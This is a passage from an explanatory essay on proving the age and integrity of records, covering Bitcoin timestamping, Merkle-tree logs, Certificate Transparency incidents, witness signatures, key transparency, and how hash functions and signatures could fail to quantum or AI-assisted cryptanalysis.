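By comparison, finding a SHA-256 collision by brute force takes about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, which would take the whole network ten billion years. The ledger is therefore much easier to attack than the hash function it uses. The cost of an attack depends on the state of the mining business, and a forger could buy the machines that miners abandon. CryptoPotato's *Bitcoin Mining Enters a New Reality* reports that in late 2026 difficulty had still not regained its peak of October 2025, and that the mining company Core Scientific is leaving the business to run data centres for AI.

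Bitcoin timestamps are also coarse. Todd judges that the time in a block header is very likely right to within two or three hours, even if a sizable minority of miners cheat, and almost certainly right to within a day. He designed the proof format so that one file could eventually have several kinds of stamp, including RFC 3161 tokens. A record-keeper with both a Bitcoin stamp and an RFC 3161 token would have the timestamping authority's precise time, plus a rougher date that would remain reliable if the authority's key leaked.

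### Showing that a record is recent

A randomness beacon is a public service that publishes a new random number at fixed intervals. Including one of these numbers in a file proves that the file was completed after the number was published, just as a photograph of a hostage holding a newspaper proves that the picture is no older than the paper. NIST set up a beacon in 2013 that issued 512 random bits every minute. If a file contains the value from noon on 14 March, it was completed after that time, since nobody could have guessed 512 bits in advance.

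The operator of a beacon might see each value early and leak it. The open-source beacon drand splits the job of producing values among several organisations, so that no small group of them can predict the output. A record-keeper can also hash the values of several beacons together, and the result is unpredictable if at least one of them was. The digest of the latest Bitcoin block can also serve as a beacon value, because learning it early would require doing the block's proof of work early.

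Still, the beacon value dates only the finished file, and the facts in it may be older. The facility could add this morning's value to last year's readings. Similarly, Haber and Stornetta note that a document may exist for years before anyone timestamps it, so the timestamp usually shows only that nobody has backdated the document.

Making stamping part of creating the record closes both gaps. Haber and Stornetta's example is a telephone switch that needs linking data from the previous call to process each new one, and passes new linking data on to the next. Each call then has a fixed place in the sequence. The meter could do something similar by including a fresh beacon value in each signed reading and sending out the digest within a minute. That would date each reading to the minute, provided the meter worked as intended.

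Timestamps can also show the earliest and latest time a signature could have been made. *Time stamping an urgent neglected AI safety measure*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, suggests stamping a file, signing it and then stamping the signature. If an archive signs a file together with a stamp from 20 January, and stamps the signature on 30 January, the signature must have been made between those dates. If readers later learn that somebody else controlled the archive until a certain date, they can tell which of its claims to doubt.

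### Records older than the forger

The 2023 post proposes timestamping all public content before AI systems learn to make undetectable fakes. Even a skilled future forger can't put a new file into an old block, so any fake among the stamped files would have been made with the forgery tools of 2023, and people could examine it with the detection tools of the future. The timestamps would also help honest people defend genuine records. Mastodon user verpcr warns that people could otherwise dismiss almost any digitised historical item as an AI-generated fake.

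The argument depends on four conditions:

1. Somebody published a digest of the record by a known date.
2. Nobody who could forge such a record, and had a reason to, existed by that date.
3. No later forger can alter the published digest or find a different record that matches it.
4. The verifier can still obtain the record and the proof that connects it to the digest.

Todd's *How OpenTimestamps 'Carbon Dated' (almost) The Entire Internet With One Bitcoin Transaction* describes a large attempt to meet the first condition. In May 2017, five years before ChatGPT, his team stamped about 750 million files from the Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library. To avoid downloading dozens of petabytes, he took the digests from the archive's own catalogue, so each stamp depends on the catalogue entry being correct. The strongest digests available used SHA-1, an older hash function for which researchers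 had found a collision that year. Todd argues that this does not affect dating, because a forger who wants two files with the same SHA-1 digest has to produce both together, so both would be at least as old as the stamp. He is right about the date, but a verifier could no longer tell which of the two files the archive had held. The project also missed some items and did not stamp individual web pages, of which the archive had captured more than half a trillion.

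Cryptography cannot show that the condition about forgers holds. Todd says that if he had known in 2008 that Bitcoin was coming, he could have timestamped fake founding documents, and the timestamps would have been real. Someone who foresees a dispute over an online chat can timestamp two conflicting versions and later produce the convenient one. Haber and Stornetta address this problem by identifying documents that are "tamper-unpredictable", meaning that the knowledge or motive needed to falsify them arose only long after they were written. A company that timestamps every document each day can't know which ones will prove incriminating. The electricity readings are not tamper-unpredictable, because the facility agreed to the cap before the meter took its first reading and therefore knew from the start which figures it would prefer.

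The date when a forgery became possible is less certain, because forgery tools improve gradually and their owners may keep them secret. The date of the timestamp also matters more than the age of the document. A 2024 timestamp on an article dated 1995 rules out forgery with tools invented after 2024, but not a forgery made in 2023.

The third condition is hardest to meet against a superintelligent AI that could rewrite all the evidence about the past, the threat discussed in *timestamping through the Singularity*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong. As a defence, its author stamped the torrent files for online collections holding about 90 million scientific articles and 7 million books. Torrent files contain digests for downloading data in pieces. One commenter objects that such an AI could outcompute all the miners, or simply alter every physical copy of the ledger. Another replies that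 the work on top of the stamp would still be hard to duplicate, and that any false history would need just as much work behind it.

The reply is sound against a forger who relies on cleverness alone, but weak against one with vastly more hardware. A forger with a thousand times the network's present power could replace almost three years of blocks in a day, and a verifier would then need a copy of the old chain that the forger had not reached. The author also used two further hash functions, SHA-512 and BLAKE3, in case one failed, but admits that OpenTimestamps ultimately reduces everything to a SHA-256 digest.

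Proofs can also disappear for ordinary reasons. In March 2024 verpcr told Todd that the web page with the Internet Archive timestamps was still down after more than five years. Todd replied that there had been no progress on stamping the archive and that, as he understood it, some people there refused to have anything to do with Bitcoin. The two proofs printed in the LessWrong post are unfinished. They end with the addresses of three calendar servers, and a reader needs a completed copy from the author or one of those servers to trace them to a Bitcoin block.

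Files may also change after they are stamped. Commenters on the 2023 post point out that people edit what they publish, and that an image host might one day recompress all its pictures. An altered file would not match its stamp, so its owner would need an archived original and would have to persuade the verifier that the difference was unimportant. The commenters also doubt the post's budget of less than $100,000 a year. The digests for 780 billion items would fit on about 50 terabytes of disks, but computing them means reading more than 100 petabytes, and one commenter estimates that a full-time engineer would cost $130,000 to $250,000 a year.

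A missing timestamp would be evidence of forgery only if nearly everybody used timestamps. Most people who film something today don't get it timestamped, so in ten years a genuine video from 2026 will often have no more proof of its date than a fake.

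## Append-only logs and the risk of two versions

A timestamp covers one file, but the facility's meter adds an entry every hour for years. A verifier wants to know that old entries have not been changed or removed as new ones were added. A hash chain of the nightly digests seems to provide this assurance, because the newest digest depends on every file since the first.

Suppose the facility sends its nightly digest to both the verifier of the electricity cap and the grid company, which knows roughly how much power it delivered. From 14 March the facility keeps two chains, with a 3 a.m. reading of 412 in the grid company's version and 312 in the verifier's. Each digest follows correctly from the one before it, so either outsider can recheck their version for years without finding a fault. Collision resistance doesn't prevent this, because it only stops the facility from putting two histories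 behind the same digest, and these histories have different digests. Showing different histories to different parties is called presenting a split view.

Long chains are also slow to check. To check whether tonight's digest extends last year's, the verifier has to hash every file in between. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, estimated that proving one event belongs to a chain of 80 million might take 800 megabytes of data, while their own design needed 3 kilobytes. Their design stores the events as the leaves of a Merkle tree that grows to the right, and most append-only logs now use some version of it.

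### Proving that a log has only grown

The record-keeper, usually called the log's operator, signs the root of the tree together with the number of entries. This signed summary is the log head. Suppose the facility sends the verifier a log head after four readings and another after seven. In the tree for seven readings, each label below stands for the digest that covers those readings:

```
                1–7
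              /     \
           1–4       5–7
          /   \     /   \
       1–2   3–4  5–6    7
       / \   / \  / \
      1   2 3   4 5   6
```

When the log had four entries, its root was the digest 1–4. That digest is still in the larger tree, because new readings are added only on the right. The verifier already has it, so the facility needs to send only the digest 5–7. The verifier hashes the two together and compares the result with the new root. If they match, the first four readings are the same in both versions. A facility that had changed reading 2 would have a different digest for the left half, and could pass the check only by finding a hash collision.

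The single digest 5–7 is a consistency proof. The proof is longer when the old size is not a power of two. After three readings, the root, the hash of 1–2 and 3, does not appear in the larger tree, so the facility sends the digests 1–2, 3, 4 and 5–7. The verifier rebuilds the old root from the first two and the new root from all four. Both calculations use the same digests for readings 1 to 3, so the two logs must agree on those readings.

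*RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), an internet specification for logs of website certificates, gives the same seven-entry example and a general limit. For a log of *n* entries, a consistency proof needs at most log<sub>2</sub> *n* digests, rounded up, plus one. A proof for a billion entries therefore needs at most 31 digests, or 992 bytes with SHA-256. The verifier needs to store only the latest log head.

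A consistency proof connects two heads that the same person holds, so it does not expose a split view by itself. The facility can keep two trees and give the grid company valid proofs from one and the verifier valid proofs from the other. But no later head can extend both versions, so the facility has to keep the grid company and the verifier from comparing heads for as long as the log exists. If they compare heads for the same number of entries, they will find two different roots, both signed by the facility. Anyone can check that evidence, and the facility can't claim the signatures were forged unless somebody has stolen its key.

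### Certificate Transparency

The best-known append-only logs record the certificates that websites use. When a browser connects to a site, the site presents a certificate. In it, a company or agency called a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to the site's domain name. A browser trusts many authorities, and any of them can vouch for almost any site. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that in 2011 intruders broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. In response, Google and others set up logs under the name Certificate Transparency. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs some of them.

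Before issuing a certificate, an authority normally sends a preliminary version, the precertificate, to several logs. Each log operator returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry, and the authority puts these timestamps in the final certificate. Anyone can submit certificates, but to prevent flooding, operators accept only those that lead back to a recognised authority. Domain owners, or monitoring services that work for them, check the logs for certificates the owners did not order. Laurie and colleagues stress that the logs make it possible for an affected site to find out about a false certificate, but don't prevent an authority from issuing one.

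Browsers give authorities an incentive to take part. Under Google Chrome's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a certificate valid for up to 180 days needs timestamps from two logs and a longer-lived one needs them from three, and at least two different operators must run those logs. Chrome stops enforcing the rule if it has gone 70 days without a fresh list of logs. Firefox has required about two timestamps on desktop computers since February 2025, according to Keeler's *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms* (2025). It added the same requirement on phones that November, in version 145, according to Mozilla's *Firefox for Android Release Notes* (2025). However, a user named hello reported in *CT not enforced if no SCTs is sent* that this version still opened a test site without any timestamps, a report that was unconfirmed when last seen.

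A timestamp shows only that an operator promised to log a certificate. The browser accepts it without an inclusion proof, so someone else has to check that the operator kept the promise. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a system that tests whether the logs are available, include the certificates they should and remain consistent. Chrome engineers take turns responding to its alarms and aim to do so within 24 hours.

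### A flipped bit in Yeti 2022

On 30 June 2021 a monitoring program called Cert Spotter downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries of Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate authority DigiCert, and computed their root. The result did not match the root that DigiCert had signed. In *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK*, Cert Spotter's developer, Ayer (2021), describes how he traced the fault. The digest of entry 65,562,066 was not in the tree. He computed the correct digest, flipped each of its bits in turn, and found that changing the lowest bit of the first byte produced a digest that was in the tree.

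DigiCert could not repair the log. It had already signed a root computed from the wrong digest. To keep that root, it would have had to find a certificate with exactly that digest, which takes a preimage attack on SHA-256. Correcting the digest would have changed the root, and DigiCert would then have signed two different roots for the same number of entries, as a dishonest operator would. O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, saw no sign that DigiCert was at fault and suggested a hardware error or a cosmic ray as the cause. Chrome stopped counting new timestamps from the log on 21 July.

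Web users noticed nothing, because Chrome continued to accept older certificates with a Yeti timestamp if they also had one from a working log. Ayer counts seven earlier log failures, none of which affected users either. The check found one wrong bit among the digests of more than 65 million entries, although it could not distinguish an accident from tampering. A system that uses such logs needs spare ones, because an honest operator can lose a log to a single hardware fault.

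### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cert Spotter could find the flipped bit because a program can recompute a root and compare it. Deciding whether a certificate is legitimate requires knowledge that is not in the log, as Cloudflare learned in 2025. Cloudflare runs a service at 1.1.1.1 that translates domain names into network addresses for millions of devices. Between 18 February 2024 and 26 August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission, all of which were in public logs.

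The first public notice was a post on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than eighteen months after the first certificate. Cloudflare misfiled two reports that it received over the next two days. On 3 September, *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) listed the certificates on a Mozilla mailing list and noted that three were still valid. Cloudflare opened its investigation the same day. By then Fina had revoked the other nine, five of them within 35 minutes of issue. Fina told Cloudflare that it had been testing its own systems and had entered the wrong address.

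An attacker with one of these certificates and its private key could have impersonated Cloudflare's service to devices that trusted Fina, if the attacker could also intercept their traffic. Microsoft's list of trusted authorities included Fina, but those of Chrome, Apple, Mozilla and Android did not. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. Fina says the private keys never left its control and that it destroyed them, but Cloudflare can't verify either claim.

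Cloudflare sells certificate monitoring, so it was better placed than almost anyone to notice. It admits to three failures. Its system did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses, it did not adequately filter out the huge number of legitimate certificates issued in its name, and it had not turned on alerts for all its domains because of the resulting noise.

Cloudflare also considers the detection lucky. Most programs that look up domain names do not require signed timestamps, so the certificates would have worked in them even if Fina had never logged them. Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) partly closes this gap. From 15 June 2026, authorities on Chrome's list must log every precertificate before they issue the certificate, even if it is meant for other software. The rule does not cover authorities outside the list, and Fina was outside it.

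### Making a log worth reading

Crosby and Wallach made the general point in 2009 that nobody can detect tampering in a log that nobody examines. It follows that an operator who can predict which entries no auditor will check can falsify them undetected, so those entries are not tamper-evident even if the mathematics is sound.

Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, calls such logs "useless without monitoring". He built a small demonstration server that looks up people's public encryption keys by email address. A dishonest server could hand out its own key instead and read messages meant for the address's owner. His server therefore logs each address and key, and the lookup program rejects any key that comes without an inclusion proof. The owner of an address can search the log for keys they did not register.

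Logging the plain addresses would give spammers a mailing list, and a bare digest of an address would be open to the same guessing attack as a bare digest of a meter reading. Valsorda instead uses a verifiable random function, a kind of hash whose output only the holder of a private key can compute but anyone can check. A user asks the server for the value that belongs to their address, then downloads the whole log and searches for it. This is manageable for a small server's log but not for one with billions of entries.

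Monitors also have to be able to read a log's format. When Chrome began accepting logs with a new interface, it required every certificate to have a timestamp from at least one log of the old type, partly because some monitors could not yet read the new ones. DeBlasio (2025) proposed dropping that requirement in *Discussion*, a post on behalf of the Chrome team, because many large monitors could by then read the new logs. Chrome's policy no longer includes it.

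### Three defences against a split view

Even if the grid company and the cap verifier both read their versions carefully, they still need a way to learn that the versions differ. The oldest proposal is gossip, in which a log's users pass its heads to one another. In Crosby and Wallach's design, whoever adds an entry immediately sends the resulting head to several auditors, before the operator can recruit that person into a conspiracy. The auditors then demand consistency proofs between the collected heads. Each auditor can skip some heads as long as some auditor checks each head, and at least one auditor must be incorruptible.

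Gossip fails when the two sides have no contact. The grid company has no regular reason to write to the cap verifier, and an attacker who controls a victim's internet connection can block the messages. Even when gossip works, it often reveals the fraud only after the victim has relied on the false version. Laurie and colleagues left the exchange of heads out of their specification and concluded that users must treat each certificate log as a trusted third party. Chrome's requirement of two operators reduces the trust needed in each, because both would have to cheat to hide a certificate from all monitors.

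A second defence is to put the log heads on a ledger whose users agree on one chain, such as Bitcoin's. Each head needs a slot that can hold only one value, like the forecasters' list. Bitcoin can provide this because its users reject a second transaction that spends the same coin. If the facility puts each head in a transaction that spends the coin left over from the previous one, only one head can come next, and a split would require redoing the ledger's proof of work. Timestamping the heads on the ledger is not enough, because the facility could stamp both versions and both stamps would be valid. The facility pays a fee for every head and waits for the next block, which takes about ten minutes on average, and the verifier has to follow the ledger.

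Witnesses are faster. A witness is an independent party that countersigns a log head only if the head extends the last one it signed. The procedure has six steps:

1. The operator adds entries and signs a new log head.
2. The operator sends the head to each witness with a consistency proof from the last head that this witness signed.
3. The witness checks the proof against its own stored copy of that last head, and refuses to sign if the proof fails.
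4. If the proof succeeds, the witness replaces the stored head with the new one and returns a dated signature.
5. The operator publishes the head when enough witnesses have signed.
6. A verifier who receives an entry checks the inclusion proof, the operator's signature and the witnesses' signatures. The verifier's software contains a list of acceptable witnesses and the number required.

Witnessing takes little storage or bandwidth, because a witness stores only one head per log and a proof for a log of a billion entries is under a kilobyte. Valsorda reports that witnessing delays each new head by less than a second. The verifier doesn't need to contact the witnesses, so an attacker gains nothing by blocking that connection. An operator could try to hide a recent entry from a monitor by sending an old head, which would still have valid signatures. But the signatures are dated, so the monitor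 can reject a head if they are out of date.

A witness's job is to ensure that the monitors, who examine the entries, see the same log as everyone else. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a post from a community of log developers, emphasises that witnesses do not examine the entries themselves, so they would countersign a log of false meter readings as readily as a log of true ones.

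### How many witnesses are enough

Suppose a log has *N* witnesses and the verifier requires signatures from *M* of them. Two conflicting versions need 2*M* signatures in total, so at least 2*M* − *N* witnesses must have signed both, which an honest witness never does. The log can keep running with up to *N* − *M* witnesses offline.

| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
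|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 of 10 | 0 | 7 |
| 6 of 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 of 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 of 10 | 10 | 0 |

Requiring signatures from half the witnesses or fewer gives no protection by itself, because the operator can divide honest witnesses into two groups and show each group a different log. If any three of ten witnesses may be corrupt or offline, the right number of signatures to require is seven. The other seven witnesses can still sign, and getting two versions signed would take four dishonest witnesses.

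Valsorda mentions a way to keep a 3-of-10 rule, which lets the log run when most witnesses are down. Monitors can wait longer than ordinary users, so the operator periodically gives them a head with eight signatures. Any three and any eight of the ten witnesses have at least one member in common, so if a user and a monitor see different logs, at least one witness must have signed both. One dishonest witness is therefore enough to defeat this arrangement. Requiring ten signatures for monitors would raise that number to three.

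His own keyserver uses a 2-of-3 rule. The witnesses are TrustFabric, a team at Google; Mullvad, a VPN company; and Geomys, Valsorda's organisation, which also operates the keyserver. The rule protects users against an intruder who steals only the log's signing key, but not against Geomys, which could show one version to TrustFabric and another to Mullvad and countersign both. Requiring both outside witnesses to countersign would prevent this, but the server could not add keys while either was offline.

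Counting witnesses is only meaningful if they are independent. TrustFabric designed the ArmoredWitness, a small device with open-source hardware and software, and 15 are in use with custodians around the world. Transparency.dev acknowledges that the whole network relies on TrustFabric's reputation, and calls for more organisations to run witnesses. Fifteen devices from one supplier may fail together, so a cautious verifier would count them as one witness.

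Witness deployment is uneven. An earlier network from the same team covered several logs, including the one that records the contents of packages for the Go programming language. The Witness Network, a public project, now maintains a list of logs that participating witnesses pick up automatically. When Valsorda added his keyserver to the list for testing, a handful of witnesses began to serve it. Chrome's policy for certificate logs, by far the most widely used of these systems, does not require witness signatures.

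### WhatsApp's audited key directory

Messaging services are an obvious target for a split view. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the recipient's devices can read them, but the sender's phone gets the recipient's public key from WhatsApp. An intruder at WhatsApp could give a recipient's contacts a false key and everyone else the real one. WhatsApp therefore publishes its users' public keys in a directory where it can add entries but cannot secretly change old ones.

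WhatsApp groups the updates into numbered periods called epochs and publishes a digest of the whole directory for each. The directory is stored in a Merkle prefix tree, where an entry's label determines its position, so there is only one place to look for it. An ordinary log lacks this property, and Valsorda notes that an inclusion proof from his server shows that a key is in the log, but not that it is the most recent key for that address.

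Cloudflare acts as the outside auditor. According to its *Key Transparency Auditor* documentation, Cloudflare accepts each epoch number only once, in sequence, and only with a digest that no earlier epoch has used. It signs the number, the digest and the time of receipt, and separately verifies that the directory's proofs are valid. Anyone can repeat these checks with a program called Plexi.

In the table's terms, this is a 1-of-1 rule. A split view requires WhatsApp's operator to cheat and Cloudflare to sign two digests for the same epoch. If only the victim's phone received the second digest, repeating Cloudflare's published checks would not reveal it. Somebody would have to compare the phone's digest with the published one, which is a form of gossip.

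Meta's *Key Transparency Comes to Messenger* explains that Messenger uses the same software and auditor as WhatsApp, which Meta also owns. Softprom's *Cloudflare Becomes Signal Key Transparency Auditor 2026* (2026), a page by a software reseller, reports that Cloudflare now audits the messaging app Signal's directory too. If so, all of these directories rely on Cloudflare, and a second auditor would help only if the apps required both signatures. Neither auditor could tell whether a new key belongs to a user's new phone or to an eavesdropper. The user's own devices have to check that by comparing the directory's entry for the account with the keys they hold.

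## The mathematical assumptions behind hash functions and signatures

Hash chains and Merkle trees fail if somebody can find two different inputs with the same hash. Signed timestamps and log heads also fail if somebody can forge a signature without the private key. Nobody has proved that either task is infeasible. Someone who managed only one of them could falsify some kinds of record but not others.

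### What each forgery costs

To prepare two versions of its file for 14 March with the same digest, the facility needs a collision. It can write each version in many equivalent forms, for instance by varying spaces or bytes that no program displays, and hash them all. Any match between a form of one version and a form of the other will do. With 2<sup>128</sup> forms of each version there are 2<sup>256</sup> pairs, as many as there are digests, so it can expect about one match. A dishonest record-keeper therefore needs about 2<sup>128</sup> hash computations, rather than the 2<sup>256</sup> needed to match a particular digest.

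An intruder who arrives after the verifier has the digest must find another file with the same digest, which takes about 2<sup>256</sup> attempts. Long files make this easier because SHA-256 computes an intermediate result after each 64-byte block, and a forger who matches any one of those results can copy the rest of the original file and get the same digest. A one-gigabyte file offers 2<sup>24</sup> such targets. The padding at the end of a file encodes its length, which stops the simplest form of this attack, but in 2005 John Kelsey and Bruce Schneier showed how to build an opening that a forger can lengthen without changing the intermediate result. Their method reduces the work for a one-gigabyte file to about 2<sup>233</sup> attempts, which is still infeasible.

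Both attacks need room for filler, and a file that holds exactly 24 readings between 0 and 2,000 has none. Someone who wants to change only the 3 a.m. reading has 2,000 alternatives, and if SHA-256 scatters its digests as evenly as it seems to, the chance that any of them produces the original digest is about 1 in 2<sup>245</sup>. Even a forger with a perfect method of finding second preimages would almost certainly have none to find. The facility loses this protection if it adds a long random value to the file to keep the reading secret, because the forger can then vary that value too, and on average one choice will produce the original digest.

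Signatures rely on different mathematical problems. RSA, an old and common scheme, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. ECDSA, which Bitcoin uses, relies on the discrete logarithm problem in a group of points on an elliptic curve. A forger who solved the relevant problem could compute the private key from the public one and use it to backdate a timestamp token, for example. Two conflicting signed heads would also no longer prove that a log's operator had presented a split view, because a forger could have signed one of them. But a forged signature could not alter a digest that a newspaper had already printed.

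### What a quantum computer would change

In 1994 Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a large enough quantum computer factor numbers and compute discrete logarithms quickly, breaking both RSA and ECDSA. Nobody has built such a machine, but estimates of the size required keep falling. Google published one in March 2026 and set itself a 2029 target for moving to other schemes, according to The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026). Google kept the circuit behind its estimate secret, but released a proof that the circuit existed and software for checking others. Eigen Labs, a cryptocurrency developer, turned that software into a public challenge on 30 May. In about two months, more than 100 participants cut the combined resources needed for one key operation in the attack by 86 per cent, to 1,151 error-free qubits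 (a quantum computer's units of memory) and 1.3 million of its most demanding logic steps. The circuits leave out error correction and are not a complete attack.

Quantum computers would weaken hash functions much less. A quantum search algorithm published by Lov Grover in 1996 finds one item among *N* in roughly √*N* steps, so finding a second preimage for SHA-256 would take about 2<sup>128</sup> steps. These steps must run largely one after another, which would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years at a billion steps a second. Dividing the search among many machines helps less than it does with ordinary computers. The best-known quantum method for finding collisions needs only about 2<sup>85</sup> steps in theory, but it also needs a quantum-readable memory holding about 2<sup>85</sup> digests, or more than a billion exabytes.

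| Forger's aim | Attack needed | Ordinary computers | Large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare two files for one digest | SHA-256 collision | 2<sup>128</sup> | 2<sup>85</sup>, with an impossible memory |
| Replace a file after someone fixed its digest | SHA-256 second preimage | 2<sup>256</sup>, or 2<sup>233</sup> for a gigabyte | About 2<sup>128</sup> |
| Backdate a signed token | ECDSA key recovery | About 2<sup>128</sup> | Feasible |

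### How MD5 and SHA-1 failed

MD5, which Ron Rivest designed in 1991, has a 128-bit digest, so finding a collision by brute force takes about 2<sup>64</sup> attempts. In August 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and her colleagues announced collisions that had taken them about an hour to find on a large IBM computer. A laptop can now find them in seconds. The two files in each of those first collisions differed only in a few bits within a short stretch of random-looking bytes, which limits what a forger can do with them. A chosen-prefix collision is more useful to a forger, who starts with two different openings, calculates filler for each so that the intermediate hash values agree, and then continues both files identically.

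In November 2007, Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger demonstrated what that allows by publishing the MD5 digest of a PDF file that, they said, correctly predicted the winner of the 2008 US presidential election. They then revealed twelve PDF files with that digest, each naming a different winner. Each collision reduces the number of different hash values among the files by one, so twelve files took eleven collisions, which the researchers computed on a single PlayStation 3 games console. They put the filler in parts of the files that a PDF reader does not display.

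SHA-1 has a 160-bit digest, so finding a collision by brute force takes about 2<sup>80</sup> evaluations. Wang's group described a faster method in 2005, but nobody completed an attack until February 2017, when researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same digest. Their attack took about 2<sup>63</sup> evaluations, equivalent to 6,500 years on one ordinary processor plus 110 years on one graphics processor. In January 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin published a chosen-prefix collision and used it to make two encryption keys with different owners' names whose certificates shared a digest. They put the cost of renting graphics processors for the attack at about $45,000.

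Nobody has a practical second-preimage attack on either function. The best published preimage attack on MD5 takes about 2<sup>123</sup> steps, barely better than brute force. Electric Coin Company's *Lessons From The History Of Attacks On Secure Hash Functions* reports that researchers have found collisions for almost all the older functions and preimages for almost none. If a file matches an MD5 digest that an honest archivist printed in 1995, that is therefore still good evidence that no intruder has altered the file since. But the facility could now prepare two files with the same MD5 digest, so a digest it supplies today is worthless unless the file's format leaves no room for the filler that a collision needs.

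### How close anyone has come to breaking SHA-256

The best collision attacks on SHA-256 use differential cryptanalysis (Alamgir, Nejati and Bright, 2024, *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT*). The attacker picks two inputs that differ slightly and looks for a path along which the differences cancel out before the end. Nobody can find one for all 64 rounds, so researchers attack versions with fewer rounds, usually called steps. The record stood at 31 steps for more than a decade, and Li, Liu and Wang (2024) thought that the standard tool for finding such paths had reached its limit. *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since raised the record to 37 steps, 27 short of the full function.

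Some reported collisions cover more steps of SHA-256, but they are of a different kind. In a semi-free-start collision, the attacker also chooses the eight starting numbers, which the standard fixes. Researchers produced one for 39 steps in 2024. Such collisions are useful for studying the function, but a forger can't use them because every verifier's software starts from the official numbers. The importance of a claim that 39 of SHA-256's 64 steps have been broken therefore depends on which kind of collision it describes. More such claims are likely. *Organización de Zcash desafía a vulnerar criptografía con IA* (Antiporovich, 2026) reports that Eigen Labs and Shielded Labs launched a competition in October 2026 to test cryptographic algorithms with AI.

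SHA-3, the newer NIST standard, has a wider security margin than SHA-2. According to the Keccak Team, which designed SHA-3, the best collision attack reaches 6 of its 24 rounds.

### Weaknesses found with AI systems

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks developed with its model Claude Mythos Preview. The more serious one was on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering because it should resist quantum computers. HAWK relies on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and an attacker has to recover a hidden transformation between two of them. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that a certain extra symmetry would let an attacker work in half as many dimensions, but they had no such symmetry for HAWK. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic found one in about 60 hours of computing, for about $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher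 who was not a lattice specialist.

The estimated work to break HAWK-256, a small version meant only for practice attacks, fell from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>. Anthropic's program recovers one of its keys in less than four hours on a 96-core server. For the two versions meant for real use, the estimates fell from 2<sup>150</sup> to 2<sup>108</sup> and from 2<sup>288</sup> to 2<sup>182</sup>, both still infeasible. Anthropic points out that HAWK had by then passed two rounds of expert review over two years. Its designers withdrew it 17 hours after the announcement, though the security vendor Qtonic Quantum notes that they had known of the attack since June. The result concerns signatures and does not affect hash chains. It also put no existing record in doubt, because HAWK never became a standard.

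The other attack was on a version of AES, the most widely used encryption standard, reduced from ten rounds to seven. It is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier attacks on that version, but it is impractical because the attacker would need to see about 2<sup>105</sup> messages of their own choosing encrypted under one key. Anthropic measured the parts of the attack and projected the total, and two researchers spent nearly a month checking the method. AES does not hash or sign files, so the attack does not affect hash chains or signatures. A better attack could expose statements that people had published in encrypted form to reveal later.

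Anthropic released four more papers on 30 November, this time from an unreleased Claude model. Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one describes a new quantum attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two lattice standards that governments want people to adopt before quantum computers arrive. The other three support the security of lattice schemes. A new panel of outside cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, saw the papers before publication and found that they contained no new way to break widely used lattice schemes with ordinary computers. Even against the weakest versions of the two standards, the quantum attack would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations.

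The panel called its statement an initial assessment and expects researchers to make the attack more efficient. Mathematicians have not yet checked the proofs independently. Anthropic supplied versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step, but only AI models have compared the formal statements with what the papers claim. ML-DSA is a signature scheme, so a much better attack could one day affect signed timestamps and log heads, but not hash chains.

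Claims in this field can also be refuted within weeks. Keyfactor, which sells certificate software, reports that on 31 July a researcher named Simon posted a result that would have undermined lattice schemes designed to resist quantum computers, and that three others refuted it on 15 August.

### Could a language model break a hash function?

In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) argues that nothing like the HAWK attack will happen to established hash functions or to ciphers such as AES. He helped design the BLAKE family of hash functions, so he has both expertise and a stake in the answer. He says this is mainly because these functions have no mathematical structure to exploit. HAWK has a clean algebraic structure, and its weakness was a symmetry that nobody had noticed. BLAKE3 is a long sequence of additions, bit rotations and XORs (an XOR outputs 1 where two bits differ).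 Additions disrupt any pattern that the XORs would preserve, and vice versa. SHA-256 works in much the same way.

Aumasson adds that the layout of most such functions is provably secure if the core is, so the core is the only target. Nearly every known attack on a core is some form of differential cryptanalysis, which people have studied for thousands of hours. The work is also partly experimental, because cryptanalysts often measure a bias in the output without knowing why it exists. Aumasson thinks this makes it harder for a language model.

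The argument from structure is the strongest of these reasons. It fits what happened in July, when the same model halved HAWK's effective key length but gained only a constant factor on a shortened AES. Aumasson also names exceptions that follow from it, such as Poseidon, a hash function with deliberately simple algebra. The argument from exploration is weaker, because experts had explored collision attacks on SHA-256 for over a decade without getting past 31 steps, and then the record moved to 37. Experimental work also doesn't look like much of an obstacle to AI systems that can write and run their own programs. The Hacker News reports that on *CryptanalysisBench*, a set of 191 tasks published in July, five models broke 65 to 86 per cent of the easier schemes, and six to twelve full-strength ones in a harder group.

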